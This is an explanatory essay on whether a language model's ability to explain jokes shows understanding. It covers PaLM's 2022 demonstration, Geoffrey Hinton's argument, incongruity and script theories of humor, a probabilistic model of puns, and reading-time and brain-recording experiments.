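# What Humor Comprehension Can and Cannot Show About Machine Understanding

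## The claim that explaining a joke shows understanding

Humor comprehension is the ability to work out the point of a joke. Psychologists and linguists have long studied it in people, and since 2022 computer scientists have also studied it in language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions and reason step by step. A language model can write a short explanation of why a joke is funny. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, takes this as a sign that the models understand. Other researchers think a model could write the same explanation by imitating ones in its training text, without understanding the joke. Jokes make an attractive test because they leave their point unsaid, so anyone explaining a joke has to supply something its text does not contain.

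### The PaLM demonstration

On April 4, 2022, Google announced PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which had 540 billion parameters and was then one of the largest language models in existence. It was trained on web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) said the model could give "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web" and included one joke as an example. The paper reported that PaLM solved 58 percent of a standard set of school arithmetic problems, but it gave no score for joke explanations, so readers could not tell how often those were wrong.

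The researchers used a two-shot prompt, which gave the model two worked examples followed by the new joke. The model then continued the text. The instruction was "Explain this joke", with a mark to show where the joke began. Two examples are enough to show a model the form, length and tone of an explanation, but they do not contain the point of the next joke.

The test jokes apparently did not come from the training data. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes — but it's great at analyzing them* (2022) reproduces a passage of Google's technical paper in which the researchers say they wrote all the jokes themselves. They also concede that the jokes "share abstract premises with existing jokes", such as wordplay, humorous analogies and reversed expectations. A joke with entirely new wording can still follow the same pattern as thousands of older jokes.

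The Decoder's *Google PaLM* describes one of the jokes, which compared a pod, Google's name for a large cluster of its AI chips, to a whale, an animal that also travels in pods. In another, which Vice printed with PaLM's explanation, the question is "What's the difference between a zebra and an umbrella?" and the answer is that one is a striped relative of the horse and the other keeps the rain off. PaLM called this an "anti-joke" and wrote that it was funny because the answer was obvious when "you were expecting a funny answer".

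PaLM's explanation is correct, since an anti-joke has the form of a riddle and a plainly literal reply. But the explanation mentions neither zebras nor umbrellas, and it would fit any other anti-joke equally well. To produce it, the model had to detect somehow that the reply contained no pun, which was a real achievement for a system in 2022. It did not have to identify anything specific to this joke. The whale joke is the better test because a good explanation of it has to name both senses of "pod".

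### Hinton's criterion

Hinton was working at Google when PaLM appeared, and he has talked about its explanations of jokes in interviews ever since. On the day his departure from Google became public in 2023, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and said, "That shocked me." It led him to think that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence.

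By 2025, Geoffrey Hinton was describing joke explanation as a test he had long had in mind. In June of that year, the podcast host Steven Bartlett asked him whether there had been a eureka moment. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hinton replied that the closest thing to one was PaLM saying why a joke was funny, which he had always thought of as a landmark: "If it can say why a joke's funny, it really does understand." He repeated the point in June 2026 on Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast. According to CEOInterviews' transcript, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he said that joke explanation "had always been a criterion for me" and that anyone who understands why a joke is funny has "to understand quite a lot".

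Hinton's 2025 and 2026 remarks sound similar but contain different arguments. In 2025 he inferred understanding from the ability to say why a joke is funny. In 2026 he assumed that a model understands the joke and argued that it must therefore understand much else. Someone could accept either inference and reject the other.

Fortune (2024), citing Wired, reported that Hinton had asked a chatbot to explain a joke he had made up himself. If so, the model could not have been repeating an explanation of that joke. But Fortune printed neither the joke nor the answer, and Hinton was the only judge. The experience is interesting because it changed an expert's mind, but it is weak evidence for anyone else because it involves only one joke, with no record of the exchange and no comparison with a joke the model should have failed to explain.

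Hinton's claims about current models go well beyond humor. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, quotes him as believing that they are "already conscious". The inference from explaining a joke to understanding it does not depend on that belief, since a model might understand a joke, in the sense of working out its point, whether or not it has subjective experience.

### How a language model learns, and what that leaves open

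Hinton explained the training in plain terms to Jon Stewart in October 2025, in another interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Engineers give the network the start of a document that somebody wrote. The network turns each word into a pattern of active features, so that "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" produce nearly the same pattern, and these features interact to produce a probability for each possible next word. A procedure called backpropagation then compares the prediction with the actual next word and works out, for every connection at once, whether to strengthen or weaken it to make that word slightly more probable next time. Most of the learning happens this way. Afterwards people rate the model's output as good or bad, and further training moves the model towards what they approved.

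An old pun shows what this procedure rewards: "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." Suppose the network has reached the word "lost". The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct next word:

penalty = −log p(next word | all the words before it)

With natural logarithms, a network that gives "interest" a probability of 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 1.6, and one that gives it 0.9 incurs about 0.1. A network could reduce its penalty this much by connecting bankers with one sense of "interest" and losing enthusiasm with the other, or by training on the same sentence fifty times, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

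Explanations raise the same difficulty. People on the web explain puns in stock phrases about plays on words and double meanings, and training makes those phrases probable after a text shaped like a pun. The people who later rate the model's answers see only the finished text, so they may also reward an explanation that merely reads well. Pattern matching is therefore a serious rival account of what PaLM did. On this account, PaLM produced the right answer from surface resemblance to earlier text, without working out how the particular joke works.

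Hinton has heard this objection many times. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded by the Nobel Prize organization in December 2024, he complained that some scientists still call the models' performance "just a statistical trick" despite all the evidence. In the lecture abstract *Living with Alien Beings*, he dismisses the related charge that they are "stochastic parrots" as a "crazy idea". He has three replies to the objection.

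Hinton argues that people choose their words in much the same way as chatbots. He told Stewart that a speaker's brain also turns the words so far into patterns of active features, which then activate the features of a fitting next word. In the blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023), a statistician answering a similar remark accepted the description of chatbots but disagreed about people. He thought that people do a good deal of autocomplete-like association, often usefully, but that they also reason logically, which is a different activity. That seems right, but people can explain jokes by association too. Someone who once heard the banker pun explained can repeat the explanation at dinner without thinking about it. Association is therefore not a defect peculiar to machines, and we need to find out whether association or reasoning produced any given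 explanation, human or artificial.

Another reply appeals to a model's limited storage. Before GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, could search the web, Hinton asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the time and energy scales differ greatly but both are chain reactions, since a hotter heap generates heat faster and a bomb with more neutrons generates neutrons faster. Hinton told Bartlett that a model has perhaps a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, but has to hold thousands of times more knowledge than a person. It can do this only through compression, by storing once what chain reactions have in common and then how they differ. This is a good reason to expect training to produce more than a list of remembered sentences, but it does not show how the model arrived at any one answer. A network may have an economical representation of chain reactions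 and still explain a famous pun from memory, and somebody may have compared compost to bombs in print before Hinton asked.

Hinton gave his bluntest reply in June 2026, quoted by CEOInterviews: "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question". Taken literally this is false, since a textbook's answer key contains correct answers without understanding anything. But Hinton was speaking of a system that can take any question, including ones nobody has thought of yet, which no answer key covers. The strength of his reply therefore depends on how good the case is that the questions were new.

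### Five abilities that "getting a joke" can mean

Everyday talk about getting a joke runs together several abilities that can come apart. The banker pun is simple enough to show all five.

Recognition means being able to tell that the sentence is a joke. Much of the evidence for this is in its form, which combines a former occupation, a "but" and a short final clause. A reader could learn to pick out such sentences without understanding them. *Do ChatGPT and Co. understand humor?*, published in the University of Bern's uniAKTUELL, notes that automatic recognition already works relatively well on highly rule-bound humor such as knock-knock jokes, and treats recognizing what is funny as separate from explaining why.

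Comprehending a joke means working out its point, and explaining it means putting that point into words. In the joke about the banker who "lost interest," the listener first takes the phrase to mean that the banker got bored, then sees that interest is also what banks charge and pay, so a banker could lose it in that sense too. People often comprehend a joke without being able to explain it. A ten-year-old may laugh in the right place but, when a younger brother asks what is funny, only be able to repeat the line.

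Appreciation is finding the joke funny or judging how funny it is. Many people fully understand the banker pun and groan. Production is making a new joke, such as one about a plumber or a judge that works on the same principle. Hinton separated production from explanation when discussing PaLM. Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* describes a University of Toronto seminar where he said that AI was still terrible at telling jokes, especially at landing the punchline, though he expected it to improve.

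Joke-explanation tests measure only the ability to explain jokes, but people want to use them to draw conclusions about comprehension. That inference is usually safe for humans, because few people know explanations of jokes they do not get. A language model has been trained on a great many explanations, so it might explain a joke well without understanding it. Inferring comprehension from a model's explanation therefore needs an argument.

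### The argument in four premises

Hinton's remarks, laid out in full, form an argument from joke explanation: the model explains this joke correctly, so the model understands. This argument needs four premises.

- P1: The model explains the joke correctly. Careful readers would defeat this by showing that the explanation misses the point of the joke or makes one up.
- P2: It did so by working out what the joke turns on, and not by recall or surface cues. Evidence that the model had met the joke's explanation in training and was repeating it, or that it offers the same explanation after someone has removed the point, would defeat this.
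- P3: Working out what a joke turns on is understanding the joke. A good reason to think that understanding requires something further, such as amusement or some experience of the things the words are about, would defeat this.
- P4: Understanding jokes shows understanding more widely. A model that worked out jokes reliably and failed at other tasks calling for the same kinds of knowledge and inference would defeat this.

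The PaLM demonstration supports P1 for a handful of jokes. It also gives P2 some support, because the researchers wrote the jokes themselves and the model could hardly have recalled explanations of them. The model may still have relied on familiar templates, as the researchers' remark about shared premises implies.

One way to test this claim is to change a word in the pun "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest." "I used to be a banker, but I lost patience" keeps the joke's form but has no double meaning. A model that had worked out the original should notice that the pun is gone. If it still explains the double meaning of "interest", or finds a financial sense in "patience", its success with the original may have been a response to the joke's form.

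P2 is a claim about how the model got its answer, and no single answer can establish it, however good. In a passage quoted by Big Technology, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar point about claims of machine consciousness. He argues that no detail of an observation can make it convincing evidence on its own, because the context matters too. For jokes, the relevant context includes the model's training data and how the model responds to close variants of the joke.

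Experiments on models can bear on P1 and P2, and on P4 if they include tasks other than jokes. P3, however, equates an activity with understanding, and whether that is fair depends partly on what people do in the second or so between hearing "I lost interest" and getting the joke.

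## How a listener works out a joke

Most theories of how a listener works out a joke start from incongruity, the clash between what the joke leads the listener to expect and what it delivers. Many add a resolution, a second reading that makes sense of the clash. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, cites a list of 24 authors who connected humor with incongruity, the earliest writing in 1759.

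Ritchie wanted to turn the idea into something a computer could run, and he found that these authors meant several different things by "incongruity". They also disagreed about where it was in a given joke, such as "Why did the cookie cry? Its mother had been a wafer so long." One psychologist thought that listeners first take "wafer" as a kind of cookie, are puzzled, and then recover the words "away for". Two critics replied that most people hear "away for" first. Another pair of researchers counted three incongruities, including the cookie having a mother.

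The theories are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same joke. This one was a favorite example of the linguist Victor Raskin, and other humor researchers have reused it ever since. A patient with bronchitis comes to the door and whispers, "Is the doctor at home?" "No," the doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back. "Come right in."

### Suls's two-stage model

In 1972 the psychologist Jerry Suls described getting a joke as a kind of problem solving. His model has two stages, noticing that the ending does not fit and finding a reason why it does. In Ritchie's summary, the listener goes through these steps:

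1. The listener takes in the setting, forms an outline of the story and predicts what will come next.
2. If the next piece of text matches the prediction, the listener adds it to the outline and carries on. A story that matches all the way to the end produces no surprise and no laughter.
3. If the text does not match and the story is still going on, the listener is puzzled.
4. If the mismatch comes at the end, the listener looks for a "cognitive rule" that makes the ending follow from what came before. Finding one leads to laughter, and failing to find one leaves the listener puzzled.

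In the doctor joke, the listener hears "No" and expects the wife to send the patient away or tell him when to come back, so "Come right in" does not fit. The invitation follows from the "No" once the listener applies the rule that a woman who wants to be alone with a man will be glad her husband is out.

The model does not require any word or phrase to have two meanings, so it also covers jokes without puns. In one of Suls's examples, a woman orders a whole fruit cake and asks the waitress to cut it into four pieces, not eight, because she is on a diet. The rule here, that fewer pieces means less cake, is false. Ritchie suspects that much of the humor in such jokes comes from reasoning that is almost sound. Someone explaining the cake joke would have to state the false rule.

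Suls defined a cognitive rule as "a logical proposition, a definition, or a fact of experience", which covers nearly everything a person knows. He was also too specific about what listeners predict. In another of his examples, a jury acquits a man called O'Riley of armed robbery, and O'Riley asks whether he can keep the money. According to Suls, the listener predicts that O'Riley will ask whether he can go. Ritchie objects that there is no evidence that listeners predict this rather than, say, "Thank you", or that the joke depends on any particular prediction.

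A more serious problem is that Suls's model does not distinguish a joke from a misunderstanding that somebody clears up. Suppose a listener hears "Come right in", is surprised, and then remembers that doctors' families sometimes let patients wait indoors. He has used a fact from experience to make sense of a surprising ending, so by Suls's account he should laugh, even though he has missed the joke.

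### Raskin's two scripts

Raskin's 1985 theory partly excludes the dull solution. It uses scripts, which are sets of ordinary knowledge about a kind of situation. The script for visiting a doctor includes symptoms, a waiting room, an examination and a bill. In *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, Krikmann (2006) quotes Raskin's two conditions for a text to be a joke. The text must be compatible, fully or in part, with two different scripts, and those scripts must be opposite in a special sense.

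The scripts in the doctor joke are visiting a doctor and visiting a lover. Whispering fits both, since a man may whisper because his throat hurts or because he doesn't want the neighbors to hear. Asking whether the doctor is at home also fits both, although the patient hopes for a yes and the lover for a no. "Young and pretty" is irrelevant to a medical visit, so it is a small clue to the lover script. "Come right in" is what Raskin called a trigger, the point where the medical script fails and the listener has to look for another.

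Raskin requires the two scripts to be opposed because many sentences fit two scripts without being funny. "I went to the bank" could describe a trip to deposit money or a walk by the river. Raskin thought that the scripts in a joke contrast a real situation with an unreal one, an expected situation with an abnormal one, or something plausible with something much less plausible. They also tend to involve basic contrasts in human life, such as life and death or decency and obscenity. The doctor joke contrasts a respectable errand with adultery. The listener who imagined a patient waiting indoors had found a second explanation of the wife's words but no opposite script, so Raskin's theory correctly predicts that he would not be amused.

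"Opposite" remains a loose term. Salvatore Attardo, a linguist who was Raskin's doctoral student, has argued that computational work now supports the idea of opposition. In *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?* (2025), he lists a study of puns in which he and a colleague represented meanings as vectors, or lists of numbers, and measured incongruity by the angle between them. This at least makes the idea measurable, but opposition was supposed to mean more than distance. A wide angle shows only that two meanings are far apart, as those of "bronchitis" and "trombone" presumably are.

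Raskin also tried to show how a listener could get from the words to the scripts. He started with dictionary meanings for every word in the doctor joke and applied rules for combining them. According to Krikmann, the rules lead the listener to the right question, why the doctor's wife wants the patient to come in, but the only answer they can produce is that she doesn't realize he won't find the doctor inside. To see that she is inviting him in as a lover, the listener needs knowledge about marriages, affairs and absent husbands that no dictionary entry for "come" or "in" contains. Raskin called this knowledge "world information," and Krikmann complains that he uses it as a deus ex machina wherever the rules run out.

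This gap in the theory matters to anyone using jokes to test understanding, because a reader who could do everything except that last step would still write a fluent, sensible account of a confused hostess.

### The six knowledge resources

In 1991 Attardo and Raskin expanded Raskin's script theory into the General Theory of Verbal Humor. They proposed that a joke draws on six "knowledge resources", ranked from the most superficial to the most abstract. Only the most abstract one comes from the script theory.

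| Resource | What it covers | In the doctor joke |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The exact wording, including where the punchline goes | "Come right in" comes last |
| Narrative strategy | The form, such as a riddle or a dialogue | A short exchange at a door |
| Target | The person or group the joke is at the expense of | The absent husband |
| Situation | The other people, objects and activities | A patient, a wife, a house, bronchitis |
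| Logical mechanism | The playful reasoning that connects the scripts | A symptom of illness passes for secrecy |
| Script opposition | The two scripts and how they contrast | Seeing a doctor, seeing a lover |

If the ranking is right, two jokes that differ only in wording should seem almost the same, and two that differ in script opposition should seem least alike. The psychologist Willibald Ruch and his colleagues tested this on 534 people, who rated the similarity of pairs of jokes about light bulbs, blondes and chickens crossing roads. Krikmann reports that the results matched the lower half of the ranking. In the upper half, a change of situation made jokes seem at least as different as a change of script opposition did, and a change of logical mechanism mattered less than either. Ruch's team considered several explanations, including that the logical mechanism is an artifact of the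 theory and should be dropped. Krikmann suspects that people were just judging whether two texts were versions of the same joke.

The list is still useful even if the ranking is wrong, because it separates what a reader can pick out without getting the joke, such as its wording, its form and the people in it, from the mechanism and the opposition, which a reader cannot state without getting it.

### From ingredients to process

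Ritchie objects that script theories describe what a joke contains but leave out how anyone processes it. Maraev, Breitholtz and colleagues (2021), in *Something Old, Something New, Something Borrowed, Something Taboo*, agree, and add that listeners interpret a joke bit by bit, so at any moment two people may have understood it differently. Attardo and Raskin had said that their theory was a tool for analysis and did not describe how people produce jokes in real time. But a joke told in the wrong order isn't funny, and identifying two scripts in a text doesn't explain the order in which a listener finds them.

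The cognitive scientist Seana Coulson proposed that listeners do this by frame-shifting. A frame, much like a script, is a structure of background knowledge in which every person and object has a role. When a new word does not fit the current frame, the listener reorganizes what is already in memory into a different frame, and earlier details take on new roles. After "Come right in", the whisper becomes a precaution instead of a symptom. The question "Is the doctor at home?", at least as the wife hears it, becomes a way of checking that her husband is out rather than a request for treatment.

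Mayerhofer and Schacht (2015), in *From incoherence to mirth*, describe the same repair as the revision of a belief. They study garden-path jokes, which lead the listener into one interpretation and then make it untenable. In one, a comedian hopes to die peacefully in his sleep like his grandfather, "not screaming in terror like his passengers". The listener has pictured an old man in bed and must now picture him asleep at the wheel. No word in the joke changes its meaning, since the grandfather did die in his sleep. An explanation based on a double meaning of "sleep" would therefore be wrong, even though it would sound like a typical explanation of a joke.

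On this view, a listener first believes one reading, then gives it up and builds another, rather than considering both from the start. This process should take measurable time and effort.

Ritchie had set out a similar sequence of steps for a program. It would have to choose the most obvious reading of the set-up, predict how the text might continue, notice that the punchline does not fit, and go back for a reading that covers both. Each step is hard, partly because nothing in a printed joke marks where the punchline starts. A program that treats every oddity as a sign of one will mistake a talking kangaroo for a punchline, when jokes expect their audience to accept such things. He concluded that these steps would equally well describe a person recovering from an ordinary misunderstanding. Only a final step, in which the program assessed whether the contrast between the readings was amusing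 or the hidden reading absurd or taboo, would be specific to humor.

### A mathematical model of puns

Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, defined incongruity precisely enough to calculate it, but only for puns on words that sound like other words. One example is "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out," which has two possible meanings, one about a hare and one about hair.

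Their model treats the listener as someone working out the topic of a sentence from unreliable evidence. Every content word either reflects the topic or is noise, and the listener does not know which. A word that reflects the topic m appears with probability P(word | m), which is high if the word has a lot to do with m. A noise word appears with its ordinary frequency, P(word). If both possibilities are equally likely in advance, the probability of a meaning given the whole sentence is proportional to

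P(m) × [P(word 1) + P(word 1 | m)] × [P(word 2) + P(word 2 | m)] × …

with one bracket for each content word. "Magician" raises the probability of the hare, and "pulled" raises the probability of hair.

The model's first measure, ambiguity, is the entropy of the two resulting probabilities, p and 1 − p:

ambiguity = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If the meanings are equally likely, each term is 0.5 × 1, and the ambiguity is 1 bit, the maximum for two meanings. If the listener has mostly settled on one meaning, giving it a probability of 95 percent and the other 5 percent, the terms are about 0.07 and 0.22, and the ambiguity is about 0.29 bits.

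Ambiguity alone would make "I went to the bank" a joke, so the model has a second measure, distinctiveness. For each meaning, the listener can ask which words in the sentence reflect the topic and which are noise. Distinctiveness is the difference between the two answers. Formally, if F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities of every possible selection of topical words under the two meanings, then

distinctiveness = D(F₁ ‖ F₂) + D(F₂ ‖ F₁)

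where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the same words support both meanings equally. With some invented numbers, suppose "magician" is nine times more frequent in sentences about hares than in English generally, but no more frequent than usual in sentences about hair. Its chance of being topical is then 9/10 under one meaning and 1/2 under the other, and it adds (0.9 − 0.5) × ln 9, or about 0.88, to the total. In "I went to the bank", the word "went" has about as much to do with rivers as with money and adds almost nothing.

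To estimate the probabilities, Kao and colleagues had 200 people rate how closely 1,460 pairs of words were related. Another 100 people rated the funniness of 235 sentences. Of these, 65 were puns and 130 were ordinary sentences containing the same words. The other 40 were puns that an assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, had spoiled by changing one word other than the punning word. The scores for the hare pun and related sentences, with ambiguity converted to bits, show how the measures work together. A negative funniness score means the sentence was less funny than average.

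| Sentence | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.82 | 3.41 | 1.71 |
| The professor got so mad he pulled his hare out. | 0.83 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| The hare ran rapidly through the fields. | 0.08 | 2.79 | −0.40 |
| Most people have lots of hair on their heads. | under 0.001 | 3.92 | −0.34 |

Replacing the magician with a professor leaves the sentence just as ambiguous, because a reader still wonders whether "hare" is a mistake for "hair". But it removes any reason for a hare to be there, and with it most of the humor. The sentence about people's heads has the highest distinctiveness of the four because all its evidence favors one meaning, but it is unambiguous and isn't a joke. "Even the cake was in tiers", a good pun about an emotional wedding, has an ambiguity of 0.48 bits and a funniness score of 1.54. Replacing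 the cake with the mother-in-law raises the ambiguity to a full bit but lowers the funniness score to 0.06.

Across all 235 sentences, both measures predicted funniness, with correlations of 0.33 for ambiguity and 0.21 for distinctiveness. Together they accounted for a modest 14.5 percent of the variation in the ratings, and that figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy because the researchers set two of its free parameters to fit the same ratings. *A Computational Model of Linguistic Humor in Puns* (2015), a later and larger version of the work, found that distinctiveness separates very funny puns from mediocre ones. Ambiguity is a condition for being a pun at all, but it does not seem to make one pun funnier than another. Linglib, a code library that records results from linguistics papers, lists a correlation of just 0.03 between ambiguity and funniness among the puns.

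The model doesn't account for word order, so it fails on puns that depend on a set phrase. Kao and colleagues give the example of some actors who made one great movie after another because they were "on a role". People found the pun funny, but the model gave it low scores because it had no information about the expression "on a roll". The model also doesn't account for how alike the two words sound. *What's in a pun?*, a 2025 study of a large collection of puns, reports that people rated puns as funnier when the two words sounded more alike, on two of the study's four measures of similarity. The model also doesn't apply to the doctor joke, which depends on a whisper rather than a word with two meanings.

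Even so, the model gives an unusually clear standard for explaining a pun. As Kao and colleagues point out, the words it picks out as evidence for each meaning are the ones a person would mention in explaining the joke. For the banker who lost interest, a good explanation mentions "banker" as well as the two senses of "interest". If the speaker used to be a teacher instead, "interest" still has both senses, but nothing in the sentence supports the financial one.

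### Accounts that ask for more than incongruity

The other main theories of humor offer candidates for Ritchie's missing final step, the one that separates humor from a cleared-up misunderstanding. In superiority theories, as Krikmann describes them, that step is a negative attitude towards a target. The listener enjoys the doctor joke at the expense of the husband, who is out on his rounds while his wife receives visitors. The novelist Arthur Koestler combined superiority with incongruity in 1964. He thought that reasoning can jump between two frames of reference in an instant but that aggressive or anxious feelings cannot follow so fast, and laughter discharges the leftover feeling. Superiority explains why so many jokes have a target, but it does little to explain the banker joke, in which the banker mocks nobody except perhaps himself. Koestler's critics similarly objected that laughter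 is often not aggressive at all.

In 2010 the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed the benign violation theory, which holds that people are amused when they see something as wrong or threatening and, at the same time, as harmless. The violation may be of a moral rule, of manners, or of the rules of language, so the theory covers puns. In the doctor joke the wife is about to break her marriage vows, but she is fictional and nobody gets hurt. A man who had just discovered his own wife's affair would understand the joke but might not find it funny. The theory explains well why the same joke amuses one person and offends another. It is less good at predicting what will count as a violation, since almost any surprise breaks some expectation.

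In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams argue that amusement is the brain's reward for catching a false belief. People have to guess quickly about what is going on, and they come to believe some false guesses without noticing. Because these errors could do damage later, they think, the pleasure of catching one evolved to make people willing to do the tedious work of checking. The theory requires that the listener really held the belief, acquired it without noticing, and did not suffer from finding out that it was false. In the doctor joke, the listener assumes without noticing that the visit is purely medical, which is why catching the mistake is pleasant.

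The mistaken belief can also be somebody else's. Maraev and colleagues reprint a joke from the book in which an elderly driver's wife phones to warn him that a madman is going the wrong way on his highway. "Not just one," he says, "there are hundreds!" The listener works out that the driver is the madman, which the driver himself has not realized. Superiority theory could also explain this joke, so the example does not decide between the theories. Hurley, Dennett and Adams have more difficulty explaining why people correct many small mistakes every day without amusement, such as looking for glasses in the wrong pocket. They can say that the belief was too weakly held or that annoyance crowded out the pleasure, but enough such qualifications make the theory difficult to test.

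These theories mainly concern the appreciation of jokes, but they also add to what a person has to comprehend. A reader who didn't know that the wife's invitation was improper, or that the driver had made a mistake, would miss the point whether or not anyone expected him to laugh.

### What a complete explanation must state

The theories disagree about why people laugh, but they overlap a good deal on what there is to work out. Put together, they suggest that a complete explanation of a joke should state the following:

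1. What the set-up leads the listener to assume. The man is a patient who wants to see the doctor, and he whispers because he is ill.
2. What conflicts with that assumption. The wife invites him in although the doctor is out.
3. The other reading, and the detail in the text that fits both. She takes him for a lover, or would like him to be one, and a whisper suits a secret visit as well as a sore throat. For a pun, this means naming both meanings and the words that support each.
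4. The unstated knowledge or reasoning that gets the listener from one reading to the other, including any false logic. People conducting an affair prefer the husband to be away.
5. What makes the contrast more than a misunderstanding, such as a broken rule, a mistaken belief or a person who looks foolish. A respectable errand has turned into adultery in the doctor's own house.

Some jokes have little to enter under the last heading. Ritchie finds no significant clash between the two ways of taking the question in "Why do birds fly south in winter? It's too far to walk." But the first four headings apply even to that joke, and they rule out many explanations that sound plausible. For example, "The humor comes from the wife's unexpected reply, which gives the situation a double meaning" is true of the doctor joke, but someone who thought she was inviting the patient to sit down and wait could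 have written it.

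## What reading times, brain recordings and patients show

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tried to measure the extra time people need to switch to a joke's second meaning. They have mostly used one-line jokes that depend on their last word, because changing that word makes the joke an ordinary sentence. But people slow down at any word they did not expect, and punchlines are unexpected by design. A fair comparison needs an ordinary ending that is as unexpected as the punchline.

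### Reading times and eye movements

Seana Coulson, who proposed the idea of frame-shifting, and Marta Kutas compared joke endings with ordinary endings that were about equally surprising. In one joke, the speaker asks a woman at a party whether she remembers them from last year, and she replies that she never forgets a dress. When people were asked to supply the missing last word, 81 percent wrote "face" and hardly anyone wrote "dress" or "name", so the researchers used "name" as the ordinary ending. "Name" still fits a conversation about recognizing people, while "dress" requires the reader to imagine a woman who notices only clothes. Some accounts of the experiment give "face" as the ordinary ending, which would have made the comparison unfair because most people expected that word.

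*Looking back* (Coulson, Urbach and Kutas, 2006) describes how people reading these sentences one word at a time, pressing a button for each new word, spent longer on the joke endings. The difference was largest in sentences like the one about the party, where most people expected the same word. It was smaller when expectations were vague, as in a sentence about a husband who blows the savings for a new car at the movies (the joke) or at the tables (the ordinary ending). *Frame-Shifting and Meaning Construction* (Coulson and Kutas, 1996) explains that a strong expectation helped people read the ordinary endings faster, but not the joke endings. A reader who is already thinking about faces can take in "name" quickly, but still has to work out "dress".

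Pressing a button for every word is an odd way to read, and it prevents people from looking back. So in the 2006 study, the researchers tracked the eyes of 32 students as they read 30 jokes and 30 ordinary sentences, each shown whole. At first the students looked at the last word for about as long in both kinds of sentence, but they then looked back at earlier words after 57 percent of the joke endings and 52 percent of the ordinary ones. They also spent more total time on a phrase shortly before the punchline that other students had marked as essential to the joke. Their total time on the last word averaged 560 milliseconds for jokes and 498 for ordinary sentences, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

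These results fit the idea that readers go back to reinterpret what they have read. But the difference was only five percentage points, and the students also looked back after more than half of the ordinary sentences. Coulson and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a joke may differ from understanding other surprising sentences only in degree.

Jokes do not always take longer to read, either. Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Humor experience facilitates ongoing cognitive tasks*, tracked the eyes of 32 Chinese speakers reading puns, mostly from newspaper headlines. One was an advertisement for a men's clinic that solves "male problems", which in Chinese sounds the same as "difficult problems". People looked longer at the punning phrase than at the ordinary one, yet they finished the whole sentence sooner. They also tended to finish funnier sentences sooner. Zheng and Wang think that amusement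 helps people read. Alternatively, people who get a pun may move on because they know they have understood the sentence, while readers of a dull sentence may keep checking whether they have missed something.

Slow reading times are even harder to interpret because people also slow down when there is no joke to get. Mayerhofer and Schacht showed this by writing three endings for each of 48 jokes. In one joke, a child who has just turned 14 asks to wear a bra and make-up, and the mother says no and tells the child to eat up the soup. The last word reveals whom she is talking to. In a preliminary study, 68 people rated how easy the texts were to understand, with possible scores from 3 to 15. Another 24 people then read the texts word by word.

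| Ending | Last words | Average time on the last word | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "my girl" | 1,018 ms | 11.9 |
| Joke | "my son" | 1,162 ms | 12.3 |
| Incoherent | "my father" | 1,111 ms | 8.3 |

People read the joke endings and the incoherent endings more slowly than the ordinary ones, and the difference between the first two could have been due to chance. Slow reading therefore shows that a reader has noticed a problem, but not that the reader has solved it. People also rated the incoherent endings as the least predictable but no funnier than the ordinary ones, which supports the theories that humor requires a resolution as well as an incongruity.

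### Brain recordings

The time a reader spends on a word includes everything the reader does with it. To separate the steps, researchers use electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity after each word. They average the recordings over many words of the same kind, which cancels out most of the unrelated activity.

About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, whether or not it makes sense in context, the voltage at the scalp dips in the negative direction. Researchers call this dip the N400. It is small for the last word of "She takes her coffee with cream and sugar", and large if that word is replaced with "socks". Its size indicates how hard it is to fit the word into what came before, but it comes too early to show whether the reader eventually made sense of the word.

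Coulson and Kutas (2001), in *Getting it*, recorded 28 people reading 30 jokes and 30 ordinary sentences with equally unexpected endings, mixed in with 100 other sentences. After each sentence, the participants judged whether a statement about it was true. In one joke, a customer asks for something cold and full of rum, and the bartender recommends his wife. The statement was that the wife was "a frigid lush", which is true only under the joke's second meaning.

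Many participants missed a lot of the jokes. The better half answered 83 percent of the questions about jokes correctly, and the other half only 64 percent. Guesses on true-or-false questions are right about half the time, so if participants guessed whenever they missed a joke, the better half got about two-thirds of the jokes and the others a little over a quarter. All but one of the 28 scored at least 83 percent on the ordinary sentences, so they were not poor readers in general. Since healthy students who read well can miss a lot of jokes, a model's score on a joke test means little without a human score on the same jokes.

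The two groups' brain activity also differed. Jokes produced a larger N400 than ordinary endings in both groups, but only in sentences where most people expected the same word. Only in the better group did jokes also produce a sustained negative voltage over the left front of the head, between 500 and 900 milliseconds. This appeared in both predictable and unpredictable sentences, and Coulson and Kutas took it as a sign of frame-shifting. The weaker group's response to jokes stayed more negative than their response to ordinary endings until about 700 milliseconds, which may have reflected a failed search for a way to make sense of the joke.

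This looks like strong evidence that everybody notices the odd ending but only some people find the second reading, although other experiments have produced different patterns, even for the N400.

| Experiment | Readers | Was the N400 larger for jokes than for ordinary endings? |
|---|---|---|
| Coulson and Kutas, 1996 | 18 | Only in people who got most of the jokes, but in both predictable and unpredictable sentences |
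| Coulson and Kutas, 2001 | 28 | In both groups, but only in predictable sentences |
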